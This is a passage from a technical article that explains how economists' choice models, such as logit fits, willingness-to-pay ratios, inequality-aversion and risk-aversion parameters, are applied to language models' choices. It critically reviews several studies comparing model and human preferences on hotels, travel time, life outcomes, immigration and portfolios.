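Guiomar and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning moves language models towards the human region of the parameter space. They don't calculate distances, and the result would depend heavily on which parameters were included. Over the four parameters in the table of fitted values plus awareness of blocked buttons, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning is the closest condition to people. The same model at low effort is second closest, although it succeeds in only 42% of games. Without the blocked-button parameter, whose human value is an artefact of the screen, the low-effort version is further from people than all eight extended-reasoning conditions.

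A better measure of distance is how much the log-likelihood of the human choices falls after replacing the human parameter values with a language model's. This puts all parameters on one scale and ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. It also avoids false matches on single parameters. Apertus 8B has nearly the same sampling gain as people, 1.75 against 1.74, but its parameters lower the log-likelihood of the human button choices more than any other model's do. It remembers little beyond the first result, so the gain has almost no effect. Centaur 70B is close to people in memory, but its sharpness is only 0.07, so its final answers barely depend on what it remembers.

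The similarity between people and reasoning models is also partly due to both performing well. A high score in this task requires remembering most of the evidence and using it in the final answer, so any two good players will have similar values for memory and sharpness. The sampling gain is more informative because success constrains it less, and people and reasoning models still differ widely on it.

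A difference in parameters doesn't prove a difference in processes either. In the Iowa task, people keep about 71% of an old result's weight from one round to the next, compared with 92% in the button task. The two tasks involved different people and different formulas, but the gap fits the argument by Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, that a parameter may not carry over between tasks. The stronger evidence in the study by Li and colleagues comes from the raw choices, where people raised their bets considerably as the odds improved, while most of the models hardly adjusted theirs.

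Guiomar and colleagues also examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b. In one example game, this activity moved from the pattern associated with button C to the one for button A under extended reasoning, as the fitted model predicted, but stayed near the pattern for C at low reasoning effort. This is a correlation in one game, and there is no matching measurement from people.

The written reasoning for that game suggests a process quite different from the fitted one. Under extended reasoning, the model counted the reds for each button and chose A because 3 of its 4 results were red, compared with 5 of 7 for C. Bayes' rule also favours A, by 44% to 29%, so a fit can't distinguish the two methods in this game. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but choices could distinguish the methods in games where they favour different buttons. For example, if one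 button has shown one red and another six reds and one green, the share of reds favours the first but Bayes' rule favours the second. Comparing people and language models on such games would test for a shared process more directly than measuring the distance between their fitted parameters.

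## Experiments that measure preferences in money

Loss-aversion parameters and learning rates have no external standard, so comparing them between two groups depends heavily on the model's formula. Money is a more familiar unit. If every option has a price, researchers can use a choice model to express any other feature as the amount the chooser would pay for it.

### Dividing by the price coefficient

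In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms had the features that Masiero and colleagues used in 2015 to study guests of a Hong Kong hotel: view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms, and a price from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. These features allow 480 different rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random into 240 menus. Each language model answered every menu once at temperature zero. The researchers then fitted a logit model to each language model's answers by maximum likelihood, with a constant to capture position bias.

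| Model | Coefficient on club access | Coefficient on price | Value of club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Llama's choices imply a monetary value for club access more than twice as high as Gemini's, even though Gemini's raw club coefficient is five times as large. Gemini's coefficients may be large only because its sensitivity s is high, and s cancels when we divide the club coefficient by the price coefficient. For Llama, this ratio is 1.94/1.17 = 1.66. Before fitting, the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, which is HK$566 for price and 0.5 for club access. Llama's implied value for club access is therefore 1.66 × 566/0.5, or about HK$1,880, which matches the published value apart from rounding.

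The same division converts position bias into money. Llama's constant of −1.98 for the second option is equivalent to about HK$960, so Llama would take the first of two otherwise identical rooms unless it cost at least that much more. Gemini's bias towards the first room is equivalent to only about HK$100.

The ratio becomes unstable when the price coefficient is close to zero. The traveller in the first section has weights of −1.5 for an hour and −0.05 for a dollar, which imply a value of $30 an hour. If the dollar coefficient has a standard error of 0.005 and we ignore the error in the time coefficient, the 95% interval for the value of an hour runs from $25 to $37. If the dollar coefficient were −0.01 with the same standard error, the estimate would be $150 and the interval would run from $76 to $7,500. The delta method would give $3 to $297, because it assumes that the error in the ratio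 is symmetric. If the dollar coefficient were slightly closer to zero, its interval would include zero, and the data would put no upper limit on the value of an hour.

Without information about the user, Gemini's choices implied a value of HK$849 for club access. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the value rose to HK$92,562, almost 30 times the price of the most expensive room. When the prompt also showed three past bookings in which this user had chosen the more expensive room, the price coefficient became positive, which made the money values negative. A higher price now made Gemini more likely to choose a room. These jumps exaggerate the change in Gemini's choices because the money values are divided by the price coefficient, which shrank almost to zero and then changed sign. The inverse ratio, the weight of a dollar relative to the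 club, passes smoothly through zero and is easier to interpret in such cases.

By contrast, when the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its answers have no finite best fit. They show only that it never valued the other features at more than the price difference, which can be as small as HK$400.

### Models and hotel guests

To check for position effects, Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every menu and refitted the model. The table gives values in Hong Kong dollars for the original order and then the swapped order, beside the values Masiero and colleagues published for hotel guests.

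| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Minibar with wine and beer | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
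| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

In both orders, all three models value the club and free cancellation more than the guests did, and the view less. The values for the view are much less stable than those for the club, except for Gemini. Part of Llama's apparent instability may come from a misprint. Its published coefficients for the swapped order imply HK$363 for the view and HK$15 for a floor, and the printed values match the coefficients only if those two are switched.

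Wording has a larger effect than order. The prompt described the club at length, including its breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues removed this description, the value of club access fell by almost half for every model, which would bring Gemini's valuation close to the guests'. When they added two sentences about boats and sunsets to the harbour view, its value roughly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Part of the gap between models and guests therefore comes from differences in how the same room was described to them. The guests also chose for themselves, whereas the models chose for an unknown user.

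The researchers also tried four smaller models but left them out of the main analysis because they had low pseudo-R2 values, chose by position, or seemed to prefer higher prices. The three remaining models are the ones whose choices resemble a trade-off between features and price, so their results are weak evidence about language models in general.

### Estimating the money value directly

Instead of dividing two coefficients after the fit, a researcher can write the utility formula so that the money values are themselves parameters:

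utility = b × (value of the club × club access + value of the view × view + … − price)

Here b is the effect of a dollar on utility, including the sensitivity s. Economists call this estimation in willingness-to-pay space. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that this form and the usual one are the same model when everyone in a group has the same coefficients, though many papers have treated them as rivals. The two forms then have the same maximum log-likelihood and give the same money values, and the standard errors from the direct form equal those from the delta method. If two such fits disagree, either a search for the maximum has failed or the formulas differ in some other way.

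The direct form is therefore no more precise, and a price coefficient near zero causes as much trouble. The direct form can also be harder to fit, because the log-likelihood is no longer concave. If the search starts with the wrong sign for b, b may drift towards zero while the money values grow without bound. Hess notes that the choice of form affects intervals based on simulated coefficients but not those from a likelihood profile.

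The direct form is convenient for comparing groups, though. If we give each group its own b but the same money values, we get the pooled model from Swait and Louviere's test in another notation. We can also let one money value differ between the groups and test that difference alone. If only the effect of price differs between groups, that difference belongs inside the brackets, where it changes every money value. Hess points out that the direct form can therefore represent such differences, contrary to the documentation for *logitr*.

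The two forms may no longer be equivalent when coefficients vary from person to person. They still agree in a latent class model, which divides people into a few types with separate coefficients, as long as no type ignores price. They also agree if all the coefficients have lognormal distributions and the researcher lets them correlate freely. Researchers usually simplify the model by assuming that the parameters are independent, but this assumption means different things in the two forms.

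Suppose one traveller is twice as sensitive to cost as another. If a model treats the cost and time coefficients as independent, we expect both travellers to dislike an hour of travel equally, so the cost-sensitive one would pay half as much to avoid it. If the model instead treats the cost coefficient and the money value of time as independent, we expect both to pay the same amount, which means the cost-sensitive traveller dislikes travel time twice as much. Fitting both models shows which assumption suits the data better. The first assumption often produces a long tail of very high money values from people with tiny cost coefficients, and these values can dominate the human average to which a researcher compares a language model.

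### The value of an hour of travel

*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o ranked 13 driving routes that differed in cost, travel time and the presence of trucks. The routes came from Calfee and colleagues' 2001 study of American drivers. The prompts varied the purpose of the trip and the driver's hourly income, sex, age and education, and GPT-4o ranked the routes 60 times for each combination.

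The researchers fitted a rank-ordered logit, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The driver picks the best of 13 routes, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the logit probabilities of these 12 choices. The value of an hour is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient.

On the original routes, GPT-4o's average value of time was $7.92 an hour, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56. It rose from $6.74 for drivers who earned $15 an hour to $8.77 for those who earned $50. A 10% rise in income raised the value of time by about 2%, a weaker response than studies of people usually find. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's overall value of time is highly similar to people's but less sensitive to context.

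They also varied the costs of the routes while keeping the structure of the menus, which is a harder test. The second column below gives the typical value of an hour across all driver profiles, calculated from the published regressions.

| Average cost of saving an hour in the menus | Fitted value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $7.80 |
| $9.70 | $10.70 |
| $19.40 | $19.40 |
| $29.10 | $27.60 |
| $38.80 | $34.50 |
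| $48.50 | $41.20 |

From the second row to the last, the costs rise fivefold and the fitted value rises almost fourfold. If GPT-4o had given the same ranking however large the costs were, the fitted value would also have risen fivefold. GPT-4o therefore appears to respond mostly to how a route's cost compares with the costs of the other routes offered. The sample ranking in the published prompt may also have biased it towards a fixed pattern.

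Yan and colleagues regard the rise as humanlike, since human estimates also increase with the trade-offs on offer. But the only human data here come from the cheapest set of routes, so we don't know whether people's values would rise as steeply. Even the match on that set is doubtful, because the human range is adjusted for inflation, while GPT-4o was given the original costs. On the second set, where costs are about one and a half times as high, GPT-4o's typical value is already slightly above the human range.

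### Income against length of life

A fairer comparison gives people and language models the same menus at about the same time. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short biographies of fictional people and asked which of two lives the reader would prefer. They randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of death, and therefore the year of birth. Some versions also mentioned hardship at work or good health. A sample of 2,907 Americans from Prolific, weighted to match the adult population, made 29,748 choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the same menus before the human results were public, so its training data could not have included those results.

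The researchers used ordinary linear regression instead of a logit model. They regressed each choice on the differences between the two lives in log income, log age at death and the other features, then divided each coefficient by the one for income. They note that if a fifth of respondents answered at random, every coefficient would shrink by a fifth and the ratios would stay the same. This matters because, judging by repeated questions, people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. Because income enters as a logarithm, a ratio of 2 for age at death would mean living 1% longer is worth about 2% more income, and its dollar value would depend on the person's income.

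When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it responded 27% more strongly to income than people did and 84% more strongly to age at death, so it valued a longer life 1.84/1.27 = 1.45 times as highly as people did. The table gives the corresponding percentage gaps for all the models tested, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Longer life | Avoiding hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | +44% (24) | −32% (18) |
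| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | +126% (44) | +75% (48) |
| GPT-4.1 | −31% (12) | −31% (17) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −51% (8) | −45% (13) |
| GPT-4o | −5% (16) | +20% (32) |
| GPT-4o mini | −72% (5) | +34% (32) |
| o3 | +42% (25) | +76% (44) |
| o4-mini | +21% (22) | +65% (41) |

Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that they cannot reject equality between people and GPT-5.4 when it answers directly. But the interval for the difference in the value of a longer life runs from about −2% to +91%, so a large difference is also possible. Most of this uncertainty comes from the human income coefficient, which has a standard error of 14%. Every comparison in the table uses that coefficient, so an error in it would shift the results for all eight models in the same direction. The difference in the value of a longer life is statistically significant for four of the eight, including GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

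The human estimate for year of birth is too noisy for a useful comparison. Its standard error is 69% of the estimate, so the true preference could be zero or have the opposite sign. The estimate for good health is even noisier. A percentage gap is unstable in these cases because it divides by the human value, just as a money value is unstable when it divides by a price coefficient near zero.

The researchers also estimated what each of the 28 biographies was worth, apart from the features they varied. These values reflect family life, career, hobbies and cause of death. Like the other estimates, they are ratios to the income coefficient. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its values rose one for one with the human values, with an R2 of 0.84. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28 and the R2 was 0.58. This agreement is stronger evidence of similar preferences than the gap for any single feature,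 because it covers many aspects of a life that the researchers did not single out. However, the prompt told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, so the agreement is evidence about its picture of Americans.

### A choice experiment without a price

Raw coefficients are easy to misread when the options have no price. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each made 10,000 choices between pairs of fictional applicants for admission to the United States. The applicants differed in nine features, including education, language, profession and country of origin. Mao and Zhao fitted the same multinomial logit to these choices and to public data from Hainmueller and Hopkins's survey of Americans.

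We can still remove s by dividing by the coefficient of another feature. In the table, we divide by the coefficient for a college degree (compared with no formal education) and show the raw coefficient followed by the ratio in brackets.

| Feature | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 0.92 (1) | 2.22 (1) | 2.41 (1) |
| Doctor rather than janitor | 0.74 (0.80) | 1.95 (0.88) | 2.68 (1.11) |
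| Financial analyst rather than janitor | 0.23 (0.25) | 1.74 (0.78) | 2.14 (0.89) |
| Interpreter rather than fluent English | −0.84 (−0.91) | −2.01 (−0.91) | −1.96 (−0.81) |
| Broken rather than fluent English | −0.33 (−0.36) | −2.34 (−1.05) | −1.87 (−0.78) |
| From Iraq rather than India | −0.63 (−0.68) | −0.09 (−0.04) | 0.36 (0.15) |

Mao and Zhao conclude that the language models favour professional occupations more strongly than people do. Their estimates imply that people would choose a doctor over an otherwise identical janitor 67% of the time, GPT-3.5 87% and GPT-4 93%. But the language models also respond more strongly to education. When the effect of being a doctor is divided by the effect of a college degree, the ratio for GPT-3.5 is about the same as for people, and the ratio for GPT-4 is higher by only about two standard errors. For financial analysts, the difference remains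 large after this division, so the conclusion holds for some professions but not others.

Differences in direction are more reliable, because s can't change a coefficient's sign or the order of two coefficients. People clearly prefer an applicant with broken English to one who uses an interpreter, while GPT-3.5 slightly prefers the interpreter. People also penalise applicants from Iraq, while GPT-4 slightly favours them. Some of these differences may come from the instructions, because people were asked whom they would personally like to see admitted, while the language models were told to imagine being an immigration officer and pick the better case.

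The ratios also depend on the attribute used as the denominator. If people care unusually little about education, all their ratios to a college degree will be high. Using price has the same limitation, but it at least gives a unit that researchers can compare across experiments.

### Splitting a sum of money

In sharing experiments, the chooser's own payoff serves as the yardstick. Written out, the Fehr-Schmidt formula from the first section is

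utility = own payoff − alpha × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − beta × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Since own payoff has a coefficient of 1, alpha and beta are in units of money. A beta of 0.4 means that being a dollar ahead of the other person is as bad as losing 40 cents.

Suppose the chooser divides $100. Keeping $80 and giving $20 has utility 80 − 60 × beta, and an even split has utility 50. The chooser prefers the uneven split if beta is below 0.5, prefers the even split if beta is above 0.5, and is indifferent at 0.5. The same threshold applies to any split that favours the chooser, because each dollar given away costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. A chooser who always splits evenly therefore has a beta of at least 0.5, but could have any positive alpha. This is because giving away more than half costs the chooser money and puts them behind, so even someone with an alpha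 of zero would not do it.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve and Stanford, gave this task to ten open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. If the other player refused the offer, the model would keep the whole pot, so it had no strategic reason to share. Most models offered about half. The researchers treated each offer as a choice among tenths of the pot and fitted alpha, beta and the amount of noise by maximum likelihood.

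The first three columns of numbers below show some of the paper's estimates, converted from logarithms. The paper uses alpha for being ahead, so alpha and beta are swapped here to match the usual notation. The last two columns show other values of beta that give exactly the same choice probabilities when s also changes.

| Group | beta (being ahead) | alpha (being behind) | s | beta if alpha = 0 | beta if alpha = 0.49 |
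|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 3.4 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 1.49 | 2.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

Cook and colleagues report parameter values for humans from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. They conclude that every model they could fit except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people usually are.

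The data support only part of this conclusion, because the offers can't determine all three parameters. How quickly offers become rarer depends only on s × (2 × beta − 1) below an even split and only on s × (1 + 2 × alpha) above it. Different combinations of s, alpha and beta therefore fit the offers equally well, forming an exactly level ridge in the likelihood surface. Using pots of different sizes doesn't help, because the paper's formula measures every payoff as a share of the pot. The standard errors, which come from refitting resampled answers, are small for most models, but this may only mean that each search stopped near the same point on the ridge.

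There is good evidence that the models that usually split evenly have a beta above 0.5, which is higher than the human value, but not that their alphas are high. Maverick seems to care much less than people about being ahead, but if its alpha equals the human value of 0.49, its beta is 0.41, almost the same as the human 0.42. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so Cook and colleagues could not fit its parameters and inferred a very low beta. Its offers show only that its beta is below 0.5, which is also true of the human average.

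The beta above 0.5 also depends on the role in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% of the pot when it played the chooser, but recommended only about 1% when it advised the chooser. When Cook and colleagues disguised the task as a currency trade with an institutional buyer, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. They did not refit the parameters, but Scout's offers imply a beta above 0.5 in the original task and below 0.5 in the disguised one. Its preferences could still be coherent, since people also share less with strangers and might see no reason to equalise their wealth with a bank's.

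Some even splits may not reflect a dislike of inequality. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept offers of that size, even though a refusal would not have reduced its payoff. It seems to have responded as if the task were the better-known ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

Other menus would measure alpha directly. For example, a chooser could be offered either $40 for each player, or $50 for themselves and $80 for the other player. The first option has utility 40 and the second has utility 50 − 30 × alpha, so a chooser with an alpha above one third prefers the equal payoffs. Several such menus with different gaps would determine both alpha and s, and the offers from the original task would then determine beta. These choices would not show whether the fitted values predict how a model plays other games.

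## Reading preferences from token scores

When a person picks portfolio A, we learn which option they preferred but not by how much. A language model gives scores to possible next tokens, which are words or word fragments, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can record the scores for "A" and "B". A single query then shows how strongly the model leans towards one option. For a person, we could only estimate this from many repeated choices.

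### Why drawing a token is a logit choice

Software turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. It divides each score by the decoding temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. If "A" has a score of 2, "B" has a score of 1 and the other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2 and 88% at temperature 0.5. Softmax is the multinomial logit formula, with token scores in place of s × utility. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that machine-learning researchers call the raw scores "logits", while in choice theory the logit is the probability rule.

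Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is a random utility model. Suppose we add independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature T, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the noise for token i has the value e, its total beats that of token j with probability exp(−exp(−(e + (score i − score j)/T))). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and averaging over the possible values of e gives

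P(i) = 1 / (sum over all tokens j of exp((score j − score i)/T))

which is the softmax rule. The temperature is therefore the size of the noise. This is often literally how the software works. According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern programs for running language models, including the popular vLLM, draw tokens by adding Gumbel noise because it is faster on graphics processors. With people, the Gumbel distribution is an assumption about errors nobody can observe.

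Any set of positive probabilities can be written as the softmax of their logarithms, so the equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences. The claim that the scores are utilities is testable only if it requires them to depend on the options' features in the same way across menus.

### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster test this claim with seven open-weight models and five commercial ones. Their portfolios have expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The prompt describes two portfolios and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be a label. The utility formula is

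utility = expected return − a × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

where a is risk aversion (β in the paper) and the expression in brackets is the average squared return. A portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% has an average squared return of 1,000. One with a 7% return and a standard deviation of 15% has 274. The riskier portfolio offers 3 points more return for 726 more units of squared return, so a chooser prefers it if a is below 3/726 = 0.0041.

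For the open models, the researchers regress the difference between the two scores on the differences in the options' features:

score of A − score of B = s × (difference in return) − s × a × (difference in squared return)

The coefficient on return is s (κ in the paper), and the ratio of the two coefficients again gives a. The temperature does not affect the scores, because the researchers record them before the software divides by it. The scores also have no sampling noise, so any departure from the regression line means the formula or the treatment of position bias is imperfect.

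For the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster count sampled answers and maximise the grouped log-likelihood from the first section. Least squares on scores and maximum likelihood on answers can give different estimates if the utility formula is only roughly right. Least squares gives a one-unit error in the score gap the same weight whatever the size of the gap, although raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the choice probability from 50% to 73%, and raising it from 10 to 11 hardly changes the probability. Maximum likelihood estimates depend mostly on menus where the model is near indifference. Fitting an open model to both its scores and its sampled answers, separately, would show how much the choice of method affects comparisons between open and commercial models.

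### Cancelling position bias

Every menu appears twice, with the portfolios swapped. Suppose A scores 3 higher than B when portfolio X is A, and 1 lower when X is B. X then leads by 3 in one order and by 1 in the other, an average of 2. The bias towards A is 1, which raises X's lead when X is A and lowers it when X is B. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster fit the choice model to these averages. For the commercial models, they add a constant to the log-odds to account for the bias.

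If the model has position bias, averaging its choice frequencies from the two orders makes the estimated sensitivity too low. In the example, the model chooses X 95% of the time in one order and 73% in the other. The average of 84% corresponds to a score gap of 1.7 instead of 2.

Swapping the portfolios changes both the label and the position of each one, so it cancels a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that researchers disagree about which bias matters more. It also notes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a commercial provider does not share token probabilities.

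The bias varies greatly between menus. When both options are the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B chooses one label almost every time, and its published consistency score implies an average gap of more than 10 between the labels. On the menus used for estimation, its average bias is only 0.57. Buchanan and Foster argue that bias between identical portfolios has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but their other results show that position also matters when the portfolios differ. Pooled across the open models, position determined the answer in 14% of menus with a real trade-off, in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal fitted utility, and in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both counts. The averaged gap is a sound measure of preference over both orders, but a user who asks only once gets an answer subject to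 the bias.

### Choosing informative menus

The menus need to separate the effect of return from the effect of risk. This is difficult because Buchanan and Foster exclude pairs in which one portfolio is better in both respects, so the portfolio with the higher return is always riskier. If one menu offers 4 points more return for 1,000 more units of squared return, and another offers 8 points for 2,000, the ratio is the same, and no number of such menus would separate the two coefficients. Menus offering 2 points for 2,000 units and 8 points for 500 units would separate them because the ratios differ.

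*D-optimality* makes this idea precise. With two features, it favours the set of menus with the largest value of

(average squared difference in return) × (average squared difference in risk) − (average product of the two differences)²

where risk means average squared return. For the first pair of menus above, this value is zero. A larger value means a smaller joint confidence region for the two coefficients. The researchers' algorithm adds menus one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the value most. It selected 680 menus for the open models.

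This criterion suits score regressions better than sampled answers. It favours large differences between options, but if those differences make one choice nearly certain, repeated answers carry little information. Sampled answers are most informative when the menus are near each model's point of indifference, which isn't known in advance. Buchanan and Foster describe a second round of menus tailored to each model, but they kept one common set so that all models would face the same choices.

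Replacing the selected menus with random ones tests the formula. If score gaps were proportional to differences in utility, sensitivity (s) should have stayed about the same. For the seven open models, it rose by 7% to 47%, while estimated risk aversion changed by at most 12%. Sensitivity probably rose because score gaps level off when one option is much better, and the selected menus contain more extreme differences. Estimated risk aversion changed less because levelling off shrinks both coefficients by a similar factor.

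### Risk aversion and the dominated option

All twelve models have positive estimates of risk aversion, ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Sensitivity varies by a factor of 38.

| Model | s | Risk aversion (a) | Independence index | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.0045 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.0033 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.0031 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
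| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.0048 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.0114 | 0.82 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.0091 | 0.92 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.04 | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.007 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 3.8 |

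Buchanan and Foster also check whether the choices obey the basic axioms of utility theory. Every model always favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative, which shows that it treats higher returns as better and higher risk as worse. This test is easy to pass, because even a slight preference for the better portfolio counts. Preferences are also nearly always transitive, meaning that a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The lowest rate of transitivity is 86%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

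The models do worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. To test this, the researchers add a third portfolio that is worse than the original two and measure how far the log-odds between those two move. Their index equals 2/(1 + exp(size of the shift)), so 1 means no change. Gemma 4's index of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.92 means a factor of about 1.2.

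Under the softmax rule, the odds between "A" and "B" depend only on their own scores, so independence holds within a single prompt. But adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, and the model then recomputes all the scores. The logit rule therefore describes how a model draws its answer from a given menu, but the utilities may change when the menu does.

The index is a poor way to compare models because it depends on sensitivity. Among the open models, it falls almost steadily as s rises. The last column of the table therefore converts each average index into the implied shift in log-odds and divides by s. On this measure, a useless third option changes Gemma 4's relative valuation of the first two by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 4.2, so Llama is no longer the most stable model. These figures are approximate, especially for the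 models with sampled answers, where chance differences in the counts also look like shifts.

The evidence is mixed for Buchanan and Foster's suggestion that position bias and menu effects are closely related. Gemma 2 chooses almost evenly between identical portfolios but has one of the lowest independence indices, while Gemini nearly always picks the same label for identical portfolios and has one of the highest.

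In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a stricter test of independence on a different task, sorting texts into categories. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. They repeated identical calls to measure random variation and subtracted it from the results. Every kind of added option shifted the log-odds between the correct category and its strongest rival, typically by 0.2 to 0.5. Even an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted them by about 0.2. When they listed all the options in a prompt to a small Qwen model and read its token probabilities, the shifts were 0.7 to 1.1.

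Some of these violations are sensible. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer's average probability fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, whereas the logit rule predicts about 0.49. This resembles McFadden's example of the pony and the two bicycles. A menu effect can therefore mean either that the chooser is inconsistent or that the logit rule is too simple. The second explanation does not apply when the added option is a worse portfolio that nobody would choose.

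Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option nearly eliminated the shifts but made its top answer correct 8.7 percentage points less often. A portfolio study could also ask about one portfolio at a time, but it would then measure isolated judgements, which may differ from choices between options.

### Training a model to have a known preference

Nobody knows a language model's true risk aversion, so Buchanan and Foster created models with a known target. They trained Llama 3.1 8B until its score gaps matched those of a chooser with a preset value of *a*, then estimated *a* on menus not used in training. The estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

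They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but this is inconsistent with the published standard errors, which give intervals of 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459. The differences between the estimates and the targets are still small in practical terms. The estimator clearly distinguishes a nearly risk-neutral model from a risk-averse one, and the training carries over to new portfolios.

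This is a parameter-recovery study that uses a real language model instead of simulated answers. The formula explains over 99% of the variation in the trained models' score gaps. But the training imposed that formula, so the fit is not evidence that an untrained model values portfolios this way.

The training also penalised position bias and changes caused by a dominated third option, so some improvement on those tests was expected. Even so, the independence index for the more risk-averse model worsened from 0.92 to 0.80. The implied shift still shrank from 4.2 to about 0.6 points of return, because training also raised s from 0.04 to 0.72.

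### How many answers a probability replaces

Token probabilities are also useful when the model writes a sentence instead of a single letter. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents. GPT-4o answered 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices.

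A typical answer began "I would choose", followed by a brand. Sun and Zhang find the first token that settles the choice and record the probability of each brand there, which they call the model's *belief*. This is the probability of choosing that brand given the words so far, so its average over many answers equals the brand's share of choices if the temperature is 1 and no filter removes unlikely tokens.

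The belief varies less from run to run than the choice does. If b is the probability of choosing Pampers in one run, then

variance of choices = variance of b + average of b × (1 − b)

If b is 0.7 in every run, the choices have a variance of 0.21, but a single run gives b exactly. If the opening words always commit the model to one brand, b is 0 or 1, and recording it adds no information beyond the choice itself. In the experiment, the average variance was 0.111 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, a ratio of 24.

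To estimate price sensitivity, Sun and Zhang used the beliefs in the usual log-likelihood instead of the zeros and ones that record choices. They needed 5 runs per price to come within 10% of the full-data estimate in 95% of trials, compared with 93 runs using choices. For a 5% margin, they needed 16 runs instead of 383. With GPT-5.2, using beliefs reduced the number of runs only about sixfold.

With one run per price, the average price coefficient estimated from choices was −8.8, far from the full-data value of −0.46. The likely cause is separation, which occurs here if GPT-4o chooses Pampers at every price below some point and Huggies at every price above it. The estimate from beliefs was −0.47 because beliefs are rarely exactly 0 or 1.

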